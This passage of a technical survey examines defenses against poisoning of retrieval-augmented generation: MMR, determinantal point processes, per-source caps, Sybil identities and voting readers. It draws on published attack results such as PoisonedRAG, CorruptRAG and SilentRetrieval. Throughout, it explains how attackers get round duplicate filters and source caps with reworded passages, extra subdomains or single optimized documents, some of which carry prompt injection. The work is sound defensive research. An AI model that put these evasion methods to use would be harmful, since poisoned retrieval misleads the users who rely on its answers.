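MMR compares passages two at a time, so it can miss some repetition. Suppose the system has picked two unrelated passages, and a third candidate combines them. If the candidate's embedding lies halfway between theirs, its cosine similarity to each is about 0.71. MMR then gives it only a moderate penalty, even though it contains nothing that isn't already in one of the other two.

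A determinantal point process (DPP) scores the whole set instead. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes DPPs as models of repulsion that come from quantum physics and random matrix theory. In *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017) build a table in which the entry for each pair of items is the product of their relevance scores and their similarity. A set's score is the determinant of the part of the table that covers its items. For two passages with relevances r₁ and r₂ and similarity s, the score is r₁²r₂²(1 − s²).

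Each passage can be represented as an arrow that points in the direction of its embedding and whose length is its relevance. For two passages, the determinant is the square of the area their arrows span, and for three it is the square of the volume. The area grows as the arrows get longer or closer to perpendicular, and it is zero when they point the same way. The combined passage lies in the same plane as the other two, so the three span no volume and a DPP gives the set a score of zero.

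Finding the best set takes too long for large pools, so systems usually build it one passage at a time, each time adding the passage that increases the score most. The first pick is again the most relevant passage. In the worked example, the greedy DPP also picks P1, L1 and L2 when the variants are at 0.95. At 0.65 it picks P1, P2 and L1, so the attacker gets two slots instead of the three obtained under MMR. The break-even for the second slot is about 0.66, compared with 0.76 for MMR.

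MMR with λ at 0.5 gives the same result as a DPP in both cases, so DPPs are not safer in general. The basic DPP has no setting like λ, but Chen, Zhang and Zhou added one so that operators could adjust the balance between relevance and diversity. The main advantage of a DPP here is that it ranks exact copies below any passage that adds something new, because copies add no volume, whereas MMR at a high λ may still pick them.

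### What MMR lets through

MMR picks the first passage by relevance alone, so a poisoned passage that ranks first in the pool reaches the reader regardless of λ or how many variants accompany it. In the attacks described earlier, poisoned passages often rank first because the attacker wrote them for a particular question. MMR can reduce the attacker's occupancy in these cases but cannot prevent exposure, and Sung and colleagues found exposure unchanged in their tests.

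MMR also has no minimum score, so a heavily penalized passage stays in the pool and the system picks it once the better candidates run out. Goldstein and Carbonell show this with 20 Reuters articles about Brazil's foreign debt, two of which were duplicates. The duplicates were eighth and ninth in the ordinary ranking. With λ at 0.7, the first copy rose to sixth and the second fell to 19th. The second copy would still have reached a reader model given all 20 articles, but not one given the top five or ten. The most relevant article stayed first at every λ they tried.

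The same thing happens in the worked example if the reader takes five passages instead of three. With variants at 0.95 similarity and λ at 0.7, the system picks P1, L1 and L2, then P2 (0.338) and P3 (0.331), which both score above L3 (0.325). The attacker holds three of the five slots with nearly identical passages. Collapsing near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.90 would remove P2 and P3 and leave P1 and the three legitimate passages. An operator can use both rules, collapsing the close copies first and applying MMR to what remains.

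MMR also penalizes legitimate passages that resemble a poisoned one already picked. Suppose P1 is an altered copy of L1, like the false account of the bridge in the previous section, and their similarity is 0.85 instead of 0.55. If the other poisoned passages still have a similarity of 0.95 to P1, L1's score for the second slot falls from 0.395 to 0.305. L2 takes that slot and P2 takes the third, so the attacker gains a slot and L1, the most relevant legitimate passage, is left out. The formula penalizes L1 rather than P1 only because P1 scored higher on relevance and was picked first.

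The penalty can introduce a poisoned passage that the ordinary ranking would have left out. For example, three accurate passages about the same fact might have relevances of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 and similarities of 0.90 to one another, while a poisoned passage has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.55 to each of them. The ordinary ranking would fill the top three slots with the accurate passages. With λ at 0.7, MMR picks the most relevant accurate passage first, then gives the second slot to the poisoned passage, which scores 0.325 against 0.276 for the next accurate one.

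## Per-source caps in deployed search and the problem of false identities

Near-duplicate collapsing and MMR both compare the text of passages, so an attacker can weaken them by rewording. A per-source cap ignores the text and limits how many passages can share the same source label. An attacker with ten passages on one website can't get more of them past the cap by rewording them, and has to find more websites.

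The system goes down the ranked pool, accepts each passage unless its source has already supplied the maximum of c passages, and stops when it has k. As with collapsing, the pool has to be larger than k. Deciding what counts as a source is the difficult part.

### What counts as a source

At the lowest level, each passage counts as its own source, so a cap has no effect. A document is the page, article or file that the system cut into passages. An author is the account or name under which someone published. A host is a full domain name, such as blog.example.com. The registered domain is the part that someone registers, here example.com, and it includes all its subdomains. The owner is the person or organisation that controls the domain, and may control many others.

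Suppose an attacker has five poisoned passages that outrank everything else, the reader takes five passages, and the cap is one passage per source. The attacker uses a different author name wherever possible. The table shows how many of the five slots the attacker gets when the cap applies at each level.

| How the attacker publishes | Document | Author | Host | Domain | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
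| One long page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five pages from one account | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five accounts on one shared site | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five subdomains of one domain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Five separate domains | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A cap per owner would stop all five arrangements, but no operator has a reliable list of who owns what on the web. Operators can infer common ownership from hints such as shared servers or registration details, but a careful attacker can keep these separate. The registered domain is usually the highest level a system can read directly from a web address.

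Even when nobody is attacking, several passages from one document may rank near the top if the document is on the right subject. A 3,000-word article, for example, makes 30 passages of 100 words. Zilliz's *Grouping Search*, the manual for a commercial vector database, warns that paragraphs from one document can crowd out other documents. Grouping the results by document prevents this, but an attacker can get around the grouping by publishing the same paragraphs as separate pages.

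The number of strong passages one poisoned document can supply depends on how the attacker wrote it. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that most poisoning studies index whole documents, while deployed systems retrieve pieces. They split poisoned documents and measured how much of the whole document's similarity to the question the best piece kept. At the smallest piece size they tried, the best piece of a typical *PoisonedRAG* document kept only 32%, compared with 81% for documents written so that each piece made sense alone. This measures only the best piece, but several self-contained pieces of one document could plausibly compete for slots, and a document cap would limit them to one.

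Some defenses call each document a "source" without identifying who published it. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims from the retrieved documents and, for each claim, checks what share of the claims from other source documents agree with it. If one person planted three documents with the same false claim, this check would count them as three sources that agree with one another.

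### Site limits in web search

Web search engines have limited results per site for more than 25 years. In *Google 2000 vs. Google 2011*, Cutts (2011), who worked on search at Google, writes that a search in 1999 and early 2000 could return 50 results from a single domain. He writes that in February 2000 Google began showing only two results from each hostname, a rule it called host crowding. Results became more varied, and users sent letters of thanks.

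Within months, people were creating extra subdomains to get around the limit. Cutts had saved the results of more than 40,000 searches from October 2000. In the results for "buy domain name", seven of the top ten came from one domain. They complied with the rule because they were spread over four hostnames, with no more than two results each.

Google later moved towards limiting whole domains. In *Subdomains and subdirectories*, Cutts explains that users had complained that unusual searches could still return a page of results from one domain. The new limit had exceptions, because someone who searches for "ibm" probably wants several pages from ibm.com. It was also a soft limit. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Clarification on Sub Domains in Google*, Google planned to make it harder for a third result from the same domain to rank, and harder still for each one after that. This is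 closer to MMR's penalty than to a cap, since a page with a high enough score can still appear.

In June 2019, Google announced another change, saying that users had asked for more variety. It would usually show no more than two listings from the same site among the top results, and would generally count subdomains as part of the main domain (Search Engine Journal, 2019). Google could still show more when its systems determined that a site was especially relevant, and could treat some subdomains as separate sites. Fortune (2019) said the exceptions were for sites with strong expertise on a subject. The limit covered only the main listings, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results* (2019), so it did not apply to features such as top stories and video results.

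Google's current guide to ranking systems describes the same rule as a way to stop one site from dominating the top results. The guide lists spam detection separately. It does not mention AI Overviews, so it is not evidence that Google applies the same limit when it selects text for AI answers.

The exceptions make sense for variety but are a problem for security, because they depend on how relevant a site appears, and an attacker writes poisoned passages to appear relevant. A cap meant to stop attackers would need exceptions based on something harder to fake, such as a list of official sites. Exceptions can cause problems even when the site is legitimate. One reader of Cutts's 2011 post objected that people also search for companies to research them, and that extra results from a company's own site can push out pages that criticize it.

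### Grouping in search software

Operators can apply a cap without writing much code, because common search software already groups results by the value of a chosen field.

| Software | Field in the manual's example | Results kept per value |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Solr's *Result Grouping* | Manufacturer | 1 by default |
| Elastic's *Collapse search results* | User ID | The top one |
| Google Cloud's *CrowdingSpec* | Colour | 1 by default |
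| Zilliz | Document ID | 1 by default |

Developers built these features to make results more varied and easier to use. Google Cloud and Zilliz both give diversity as the purpose. When Solr added its version, Lucidworks' *Solr Result Grouping / Field Collapsing* suggested showing one or two results per website, one or two per email thread, or the top three products in each shop category. Setting the field to a domain or an account turns the same feature into a source cap, but several details that hardly matter in a shop become important when defending against an attacker.

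The protection a per-source cap gives depends partly on what happens to the surplus results. Google Cloud lets operators either drop them or move them to later pages. Suppose the pool holds eight passages from an attacker's site and one from each of two legitimate sites, with k at five and a cap of one. If the system drops the surplus, the reader gets three passages, one of them poisoned. If it moves the surplus to the end and still takes the first five, the reader gets two more of the attacker's passages, which gives the attacker a majority of three out of five.

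The operator must also decide how to handle passages with no label. In an example in the Apache Solr manual, a search matches five products but returns only four, because one has no price and fits neither price group. Dropping unlabelled passages is strict but safe, because if each one counted as a separate source, an attacker could avoid the cap by leaving the label blank. An attacker who can write any name in the field can avoid the cap just as easily, since grouping compares field values without checking whether they are true.

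Software can also apply the result limit to groups instead of passages. In Zilliz, a limit of five groups with two passages each can return ten passages. An optional strict setting tries to return exactly two passages from each document, however weak the second one is. In the manual's example, a passage scoring −0.49 ranks second, ahead of the next document's best passage, which scores 0.63. Cutting that list to five passages would keep the weak one and might drop a better one.

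### How many slots an attacker can still take

A strict cap gives a guarantee that neither collapsing nor MMR can. If an attacker controls s sources and each can supply at most c passages, no more than c × s poisoned passages can reach the reader. There are only k slots, so

occupancy ≤ min(k, c × s)

This holds regardless of how many passages the attacker plants, how they are worded or how high they rank. The attacker may get fewer slots, because each passage has to outrank legitimate ones.

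Google's results from October 2000 fit the formula. With a limit of two results per hostname, the owner of the four hostnames could take at most eight of the ten places, and took seven. If the limit had applied to the whole domain, the maximum would have been two.

If each source is capped at one passage, an attacker needs three identities to fill a majority of five slots. With a cap of c passages per source, the attacker needs as many identities as the number of slots to be filled divided by c, rounded up.

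| Slots (k) | Cap (c) | Identities for a majority | Identities for every slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A limit of two results per site is stricter on a page of ten search results than in a RAG system that retrieves five passages (k = 5), where two sites could supply four of them. Operators who borrow a limit from web search should therefore check it against their own k.

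The table assumes that the reader gets all k passages. If legitimate sources in the pool can fill only one slot, two identities already give the attacker two of the three passages. One identity is always enough for one slot, and a single poisoned passage sometimes changes the answer.

The number s includes any legitimate source in which the attacker has planted text. A site cap of one can even strengthen an attack that uses such a source. Suppose a wiki has an accurate article that answers the question, and an attacker adds a false claim to another article on the same wiki. If the false passage ranks higher, it takes the wiki's only slot and the cap excludes the accurate one.

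An operator can cap passages per document and per domain at the same time. With limits of one per document and two per domain, for example, a site can fill up to two slots, but only with passages from different pages. This allows a legitimate site one more passage than a cap of one per domain would.

### What an identity costs

The formula is only as useful as the operator's count of s is accurate. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur examined the same problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store data or do work for one another. These networks give each task to several computers in case one is faulty or hostile. If one person pretends to be several computers, the network may give that person every copy of a task, and the duplication then provides no protection. Douceur called this a Sybil attack, and security researchers now use the term for many kinds of false identities.

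Douceur argued that a system can learn whether two identities belong to different participants in three ways: from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from other participants. The only direct test is to set a task that one participant could not complete for both identities at once, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ten identities. If the system tests identities at different times, an attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and present as many identities as they like.

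Asking existing participants to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If a certain number of participants must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who already has that many accepted identities can use them to create as many more as they want. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

The same reasoning applies to sources. A search index accepts new sites at any time, so an attacker can collect them slowly and use them together later. Trusting sites because other sites link to them is a form of vouching, and the attacker may own the linking sites.

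Suppose an attacker spends p on each identity, including the work of getting its text into the corpus. Without a cap, one identity can fill all five slots, so the attacker spends only p. With a cap of one, the strictest possible, the attacker spends 3p to fill a majority of the slots and 5p to fill them all. The cap therefore raises identity costs only three to five times, which adds almost nothing if p is close to zero. An operator can do more by choosing sources whose identities are expensive for an attacker to obtain than by lowering the cap c from two to one.

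Domain names do have a central authority. Douceur noted that systems that identify computers by internet address or domain name rely on agencies such as ICANN, which coordinates those names and addresses. Registration ensures that no two owners hold the same domain, but a source cap also needs a limit on how many domains one owner can hold, which registration does not provide.

### Four kinds of corpus

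On the open web, an attacker can register three domains and put a page on each. Having to do this probably deters casual spammers more than anyone with a budget. New sites may also rank poorly in a search engine that uses site reputation, which makes the attack harder. A RAG system that ranks passages only by their text gives established sites no such advantage.

A per-account cap is weak on a wiki because accounts are usually free. It is also hard to apply because one passage may contain sentences by many editors. Capping the whole wiki avoids both problems and limits the attacker to c slots regardless of the number of accounts. But it also limits accurate passages from the wiki, which is a serious drawback when no other source has the answer.

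Shared hosting makes it hard to decide what counts as one source. Blog platforms and photo sites often give each customer a subdomain, and some internet providers give each customer a folder on one domain. Readers raised this with Cutts when Google began limiting results per domain, and one argued that each customer's subdomain was a legitimate, separate source. A domain cap makes thousands of unrelated writers share one or two slots. A subdomain cap treats them fairly but gives an attacker a new identity with each free account. Google sometimes treats subdomains as separate sites, which suggests that no single definition of a source works everywhere.

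A per-author cap works best in a company archive with verified logins. The company issues the accounts, so it acts as Douceur's trusted agency, and an employee cannot easily create more. To get a majority of five slots under a cap of one passage per author, an insider would need two accomplices or two stolen accounts. This protection depends on accurate author labels. If staff save web pages and customer emails to the archive, outsiders' text is filed under employees' names, and an automatic import may put thousands of unrelated documents under a single account.

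*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a stricter control on sources in a system that answers questions about building rules. The defense excluded every document that was not on a list of approved files. It was the most effective defense tested, and no attack succeeded through the passages themselves. Some attacks still worked because the system also gave the reader short descriptions extracted from each document during indexing, which the filter did not cover. A source cap would have the same gap unless the operator attached the source label to everything the system derives from a document. The approved list also could not distinguish poisoned new documents from genuine amendments to the rules, which users of regulations often need most.

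### Why tests of source caps are scarce

That experiment tested a list of approved documents, not a per-source cap. Controlled tests of such caps against poisoned passages are hard to find, and the usual test collections are poorly suited to them.

In Zou and colleagues' main test on Natural Questions, for example, all 2.68 million legitimate passages came from one website, Wikipedia. A cap of one passage per site would leave only one legitimate passage for each question. The poisoned passages have no real publisher, so the researchers would have to invent one, and their choice would determine the result. If they assigned all five poisoned passages to one site, the attacker could hold only one slot, but if they gave each its own site, the attacker could hold all five, and the cap would have removed most of the competing passages.

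Labelling by article instead of by site would be more practical for the legitimate passages, but the experimenter would still have to decide whether five planted passages belong to one article or five. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* borrows Douceur's term but does not settle this, because it defines a Sybil group as a set of passages that support the same false answer in sufficiently different words, regardless of who published them.

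A fair test would need passages from many real sites, with their domains recorded, and an attacker limited to a set number of identities. Researchers could raise that limit step by step and measure occupancy, wrong answers, and how many questions the reader gets wrong because of the cap itself. The formula gives the maximum occupancy at each step, but not how often attackers reach it or how much clean accuracy an operator would lose by enforcing the cap.

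## What limiting the slots can achieve at best

None of the three rules reliably limits an attacker to one slot. Even if one did, its value would depend on how the reader responds to the one poisoned passage that remains. Researchers can measure this without such a rule by giving the reader a chosen number of poisoned passages and counting how often it repeats the false claim.

### One poisoned passage compared with three

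Li and colleagues ran this test while developing CoordGuard, a filter that looks for tight groups of passages close to the question. Their main runs used the Natural Questions set-up described earlier, with three planted variants and five slots. The reader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which they told to answer in a few words.

In an ordinary run, the questions for which one poisoned passage is retrieved differ from those for which three are, so comparing them directly would mix the effect of the number of poisoned passages with the difficulty of the question. The experiment therefore changed only the number of poisoned passages and kept the question and the legitimate passages fixed, in four runs of about 510 to 530 questions each.

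| Poisoned passages given to the reader | Attack success | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | – |
| 1 | 48.4% | 42.0 points |
| 2 | 54.3% | 5.9 points |
| 3 | 57.8% | 3.5 points |

The first poisoned passage accounts for most of the attack's success. A perfect one-slot cap would cut attack success from 57.8% (last row) to 48.4% (second row), a reduction of about 16%. A perfect two-slot cap would cut it by only 6%.

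Other results from the same study suggest that false passages can mislead this reader without being a majority. With three planted variants, attack success among exposed questions was 53.1% when the reader received three passages, 54.3% with five and 52.4% with ten. With 20 passages, drawn from a larger pool, it was still 51.7%, although the attacker could fill at most three of the 20 slots. Planting five variants instead of two raised success only from 50.6% to 55.7%.

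Li and colleagues also tried an imperfect version of the one-slot cap, which found the tight group that CoordGuard would normally delete and kept only its most central passage. Attack success was 48.8%, close to the figure for one passage in the controlled test. Clean accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 32.8% for the undefended system, because the rule also removed passages from legitimate groups. When they instead used their own labels to remove every poisoned passage, which no real system could do, attack success fell to 6.8% with no loss of clean accuracy. Nearly all the possible benefit therefore comes from removing the last poisoned passage, which a cap of one leaves in place.

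### How far the 16% can be trusted

The controlled test kept the legitimate passages the same throughout, so it did not refill the freed slots. A real system would give those slots to other passages, some of which might contain the right answer. When Li and colleagues added a refill to their imperfect cap, attack success fell further, from 48.8% to 45.3%, even though some of the new passages were also poisoned.

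Refilling the emptied slots may raise the share of correct answers more than it lowers attack success. In another test, the whole suspicious group was deleted and the gaps were filled with passages known to be clean. On questions where the attack had originally succeeded, the refill raised the share of correct answers from 21.0% to 40.2%, while the share of the attacker's answers fell only from 12.2% to 8.3%.

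The 16% also applies only to questions for which all three variants would otherwise reach the reader. The controlled test probably used the questions for which this happened in the main runs, since the number of questions is about the same. A one-slot cap has no effect on a question for which only one variant, or none, would reach the reader anyway.

Combining the table's rates with the earlier exposure figures gives a rough estimate for all targeted questions. All three variants reached the top five for 52.9% of questions, and one or two did for another 41.2%. The cap lowers attack success by 9.4 percentage points in the first group and by 0 to 5.9 points in the second, or 5.0 to 7.4 points across all targeted questions. The overall success rate was 54.7%, so this is a relative reduction of 9% to 14%. When the variants also had to pass the BM25 stage, fewer reached the reader, and the same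 calculation gives a reduction of 1.9 to 5.2 points from a success rate of about 39%.

The choice of reader could change the result more than any of this. With no poison in the corpus, the reader answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly, so a single clear false statement often had little competition. A stronger reader that compares its passages might reject one false statement but accept three, and a cap would then help much more. Li and colleagues leave larger readers to future work.

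Tests on other readers show that one poisoned passage can be enough. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave two 7-billion-parameter models ten passages each, one of which carried a false claim. The attack succeeded on 37% and 38% of Natural Questions. On questions about recent news, which the models could hardly answer from memory, it succeeded on 80% and 76%.

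*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of a more capable reader, GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.6% to 31.2% when the top passage of ten was malicious. That passage used prompt injection, meaning it tried to give the model commands, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model treats an ordinary false statement.

### Readers that question each passage separately

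An ordinary reader model receives all its passages in one input, where a single confident statement can outweigh the rest. Some defenses have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. One poisoned passage then corrupts only one answer, so the attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned passages.

Xiang and colleagues call their version RobustRAG. The model answers the question once per passage, and the system discards every "I don't know". It extracts keywords from the remaining answers, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords, without the passages. In a second version, the system adds up probabilities as the model writes each new word or part of a word. It totals the probabilities that the model assigns to each option when given each passage separately,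 so no passage can add more than 1 to any option's total.

For short answers, their settings required a keyword to appear in at least a fifth of the remaining answers or in three, whichever was fewer. This gives the following minimums.

| Answers left after discarding "I don't know" | Answers that must contain a keyword |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 1 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 |
| 11 or more | 3 |

Three poisoned passages that agree can therefore always get the false answer onto the keyword list. Two can do so when ten or fewer answers remain, and one can do so when five or fewer remain. Reducing an attacker from two passages to one can therefore keep the false answer off the list when the reader takes ten passages and most of them yield an answer. With only five slots, a single poisoned passage still gets its keyword onto the list, although the correct answer may be there too, and the model then has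 to choose between them.

RobustRAG cut attack success on the two question sets above from 37–80% to 3–15% when one of the ten passages was false. Xiang and colleagues also proved that for 26–36% of Natural Questions, depending on the model and version, the answer would stay correct whatever one malicious passage contained. The proofs covered fewer questions as the number of malicious passages grew, and none when five of the ten were malicious.

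ReliabilityRAG, the defense by Shen and colleagues, also starts by generating one answer from each passage. A second model, trained to judge whether two statements contradict each other, compares every pair of answers. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives only that set to the reader. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

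Suppose three of five passages give the true answer and two give the attacker's. The largest consistent set is the three true ones, so the poisoned passages never reach the reader. If one passage gives the true answer, one gives the attacker's and three are irrelevant, the two answers tie and the higher-ranked passage wins. Shen and colleagues argue that a web search engine's top positions are hard to poison. But in a system that ranks by text similarity, poisoned passages often rank first.

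Their main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious, that the contradiction model makes few errors, and that the number of passages is large. With perfect contradiction detection, the limit on malicious passages rises to just under half. A cap of c passages per source could help keep an attacker within these limits, because an attacker with s identities could then place at most s × c passages. If the cap is one, an attacker with two identities can fill a fifth of the slots when there are ten and two fifths when there are five.

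### What a cap might add to a voting reader

Li and colleagues tested simplified versions of both defenses against their own attack. Because their questions had short answers, each method just took the most common answer from the separate passages, and the two gave identical results on every question. The figures below therefore describe a plain vote, not the full methods.

| Poisoned passages in the top five | Ordinary reader, same questions throughout | Voting reader, different questions in each row |
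|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that reducing the number of poisoned passages retrieved from three to one would cut attack success by 61% for the voting reader and 16% for the ordinary reader. Two poisoned passages that agree are often enough to win a vote among five, because the legitimate passages may be irrelevant or give scattered answers. A cap of two would therefore achieve much less than a cap of one.

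The 61% is probably too high, because the voting rates come from different questions. If only one variant reached the top five, legitimate passages outranked the other two, so those questions probably had better evidence. On a question where all three variants get in, a cap would fill the freed slots from further down the list, and those weaker passages may not produce enough correct votes. Li and colleagues did not compare the voting reader's rates on the same questions, and they did not test it together with a cap.

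Two other results from the same study support this idea. Requiring the variants to pass the BM25 stage as well prevented most of the poisoned majorities, and attack success among exposed questions fell by 19% for the voting reader and 11% for the ordinary one. Adding legitimate passages diluted the attack only when the reader counted votes. With 20 passages and three planted variants, attack success was 20.5% for the voting reader and 51.7% for the ordinary one.

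Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of malicious passages during retrieval before applying RobustRAG. They note that an answer based on the passages can be reliable only if useful legitimate passages outnumber malicious ones. Even a cap that perfectly limits the attacker to one passage therefore requires at least two useful legitimate passages. Zhang and colleagues found that most questions in Natural Questions had only one such passage among the top five, which suggests that the cap would often leave one useful legitimate passage against one malicious one. Retrieving more than five passages would help if the corpus contains more that support the answer.

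Voting can also lower clean accuracy, which fell from 32.8% to 21.6% in the simplified test. Xiang and colleagues found little or no loss in most of their question-answering tests, which used ten passages from Google Search, so the loss depends heavily on the retrieved evidence. Voting works poorly for some questions, such as those in HotpotQA, where an answer may need facts from two texts. Li and colleagues measured attack success on HotpotQA at 75.1% with the vote and 73.5% without it.

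### Attacks that need only one passage

All three rules limit repetition, so a single false passage can pass them. To exclude it with a source cap, the operator would have to identify its source as untrustworthy and set that source's limit to zero.

Several research groups have designed attacks that use a single planted passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that its attack, CorruptRAG, did better than earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues independently tested two versions of it and measured success rates of 89% and 88% on Natural Questions. But their benchmark must have planted several passages per question, so these rates do not show how well a single passage works. The two versions scored 0.86 and 0.95 on the benchmark's measure of retrieval, where one planted passage in five slots could score at most 0.33.

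The benchmark still indicates how persuasive each passage was. When Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages per question to the corpus, attack success fell to 11% for the attack from *PoisonedRAG* and 14% for one version of CorruptRAG, but only to 50% for the other version. A system that relies on legitimate passages to outnumber false ones may therefore do much worse when the false ones are more carefully written.

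*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that also plants a single document and is meant to work on questions that require several facts. The paper reports that AuthChain succeeded more often than earlier attacks when tested on six language models. The tests used mainly public collections such as Wikipedia, and only factual questions.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for one planted document. The attacker adds a false claim to a relevant document and alters the text so that it still ranks well and reads fluently. On 361,000 passages for Natural Questions, the document reached the top five for 76.8% of questions and the attack succeeded on 57.5%. On the 8.8 million passages of MS-MARCO, it succeeded on 54.8%. Qian counted a success only when GPT-4 judged that the reader had endorsed the false answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether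 the answer appears in the text.

These figures are for an attacker with full access to the retriever. When Qian used the same documents against five retrievers that the attacker had not optimized for, average success fell to 39.3%. In a sample-based test with 21 million passages and the original retriever, it was 41.5%.

Part of the 57.5% may come from how Qian chose the false answers or judged the replies. In one of Qian's controls, a document altered to rank well, but with no false claim added, still produced a 21.3% success rate, much higher than the 6.4% that Li and colleagues measured without poison.

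Qian also reran earlier attacks with only one document per question. The method from *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 48.2% of Natural Questions, compared with 97% in its original test with five passages. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the attacker to one slot, because the tests also differed in the reader, the corpus, the false answers and the way of counting success. With text matching, as in the original test, the one-document figure was 64.3%. The controlled test by Li and colleagues is therefore better evidence of what a cap would gain.

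Qian then tested defenses that don't depend on the attacker using several passages. In the vote, the model answered from each passage separately and the system grouped answers with similar meanings. The retrieval defense combined BM25 with the embedding-based retriever and added a reranker, a model that reads the question and each passage together to rescore the passages.

| Defense | Attack success | Time per answer |
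|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Vote over five passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Vote over ten passages | 31.4% | 10× |
| Retrieval defense and vote over five | 25.6% | 6× |
| Retrieval defense and vote over ten | 21.3% | 11× |

The second row is the closest available test of a perfect one-slot cap with a voting reader, because the attacker has only one passage from the start. Voting cut the attack's success rate by about a third, to 38.2%. That is still well above the 22.8% in the simplified test by Li and colleagues, even though Qian's figure counts every targeted question and theirs counts only exposed ones. A single false answer can still win the vote when the other passages are irrelevant or disagree with one another.

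The retrieval defense works by keeping poisoned documents from reaching the reader. Without voting, it cut attack success from 57.5% to 41.5%. When Qian optimized the documents against the same reranker and added word overlap to help them pass BM25, success rose only to 44.1%, and each document took about three times as long to produce.

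## Tests against fixed attacks

In a test with a fixed attack, researchers write the poisoned passages before they switch the defense on and don't adjust them to get around it. This should be the easiest kind of test for a defense to pass. In such tests, filtering exact copies, MMR, and collapsing passages by embedding similarity made little or no difference to the attack's success, while some defenses that remove or keep whole groups of similar passages cut it by more than half.

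### A filter for exact copies

*PoisonedRAG* tests the simplest form of collapsing, a filter that deletes any text identical to another in the corpus. With the filter on, the attack's success rates on the three question sets stayed at 97%, 99% and 91%. The rates for an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters did not change either.

The filter had nothing to delete because the attack produces each poisoned passage independently, and each has to work even if it is the only poisoned passage the reader receives. Two passages may share some text, but they are not identical. This variety is a by-product of how the attack works rather than a deliberate way to get past a filter.

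The filter is still worth having because it would remove four of the five copies if an attacker posted one passage five times. The test did not cover filters that tolerate small differences. Such filters would probably have done poorly too, because two 40-word passages reach a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 only if they share about 34 of their 38 three-word sequences, which separately written passages rarely do.

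### MMR in a retrieval-only test

Sung and colleagues tested MMR without a reader, measuring only what the retriever returned. They used two public collections: SciFact, with 300 scientific claims as queries and 5,183 documents, and NFCorpus, with 323 health queries and 3,633 documents. The retriever treated each document as a single passage. For each of the 623 queries, they added five poisoned passages to the clean collection, ran the query, and removed them before the next. The poison therefore made up 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus during each query.

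Each poisoned passage contained the whole query followed by a sample of prompt-injection text. The retriever merged a BM25 ranking with one based on latent semantic analysis and kept a pool of 50 passages. MMR then selected ten of them, with λ set to 0.7.

Their main measure of ranking quality is nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how high the relevant passages rank in the first ten results.

| | SciFact | NFCorpus |
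|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 without an attack | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| nDCG@10 under attack | 0.183 | 0.160 |
| nDCG@10 under attack, with MMR | 0.234 | 0.164 |
| Exposure under attack | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Exposure under attack, with MMR | 1.000 | 0.910 |

On SciFact, MMR recovered about 18% of the ranking quality lost to the attack, and on NFCorpus it recovered about 4%. Exposure did not change.

The exposure figures are weaker evidence against MMR than they appear, because a query counts as exposed whether the attacker holds one slot or five. Before MMR, poisoned passages filled an average of 5.00 of the ten slots on SciFact and 4.22 on NFCorpus. Sung and colleagues do not report the averages with MMR, so their results do not show whether it freed any slots.

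Other runs in the same study allow a rough check of this, because Sung and colleagues repeated the attack without MMR, with one poisoned passage per query and with three. If a rule reduced five poisoned passages to one and refilled the freed slots, the result should be similar to that of the run with one poisoned passage.

| Poisoned passages planted | SciFact nDCG@10 | NFCorpus nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
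| 1 | 0.328 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.232 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.183 | 0.160 |
| 5, with MMR | 0.234 | 0.164 |

By this comparison, MMR improved the SciFact ranking about as much as removing two of the five poisoned passages would have. On NFCorpus, it helped less than removing one would have. Both gains fall well short of what a perfect one-passage limit would achieve.

However, the comparison can't show how many slots MMR freed, because nDCG@10 depends on where the relevant passages rank. Suppose a query's only relevant passage ranks sixth, behind five poisoned ones. Its nDCG@10 is 1/log₂(7), or 0.36. If MMR moves the relevant passage up to second place, the score rises to 1/log₂(3), or 0.63, even if all five poisoned passages are still in the top ten. A reader that takes ten passages would then receive the same ten texts in a different order. MMR can also push down a relevant passage that resembles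 one already chosen, which would hide some of the benefit of freed slots.

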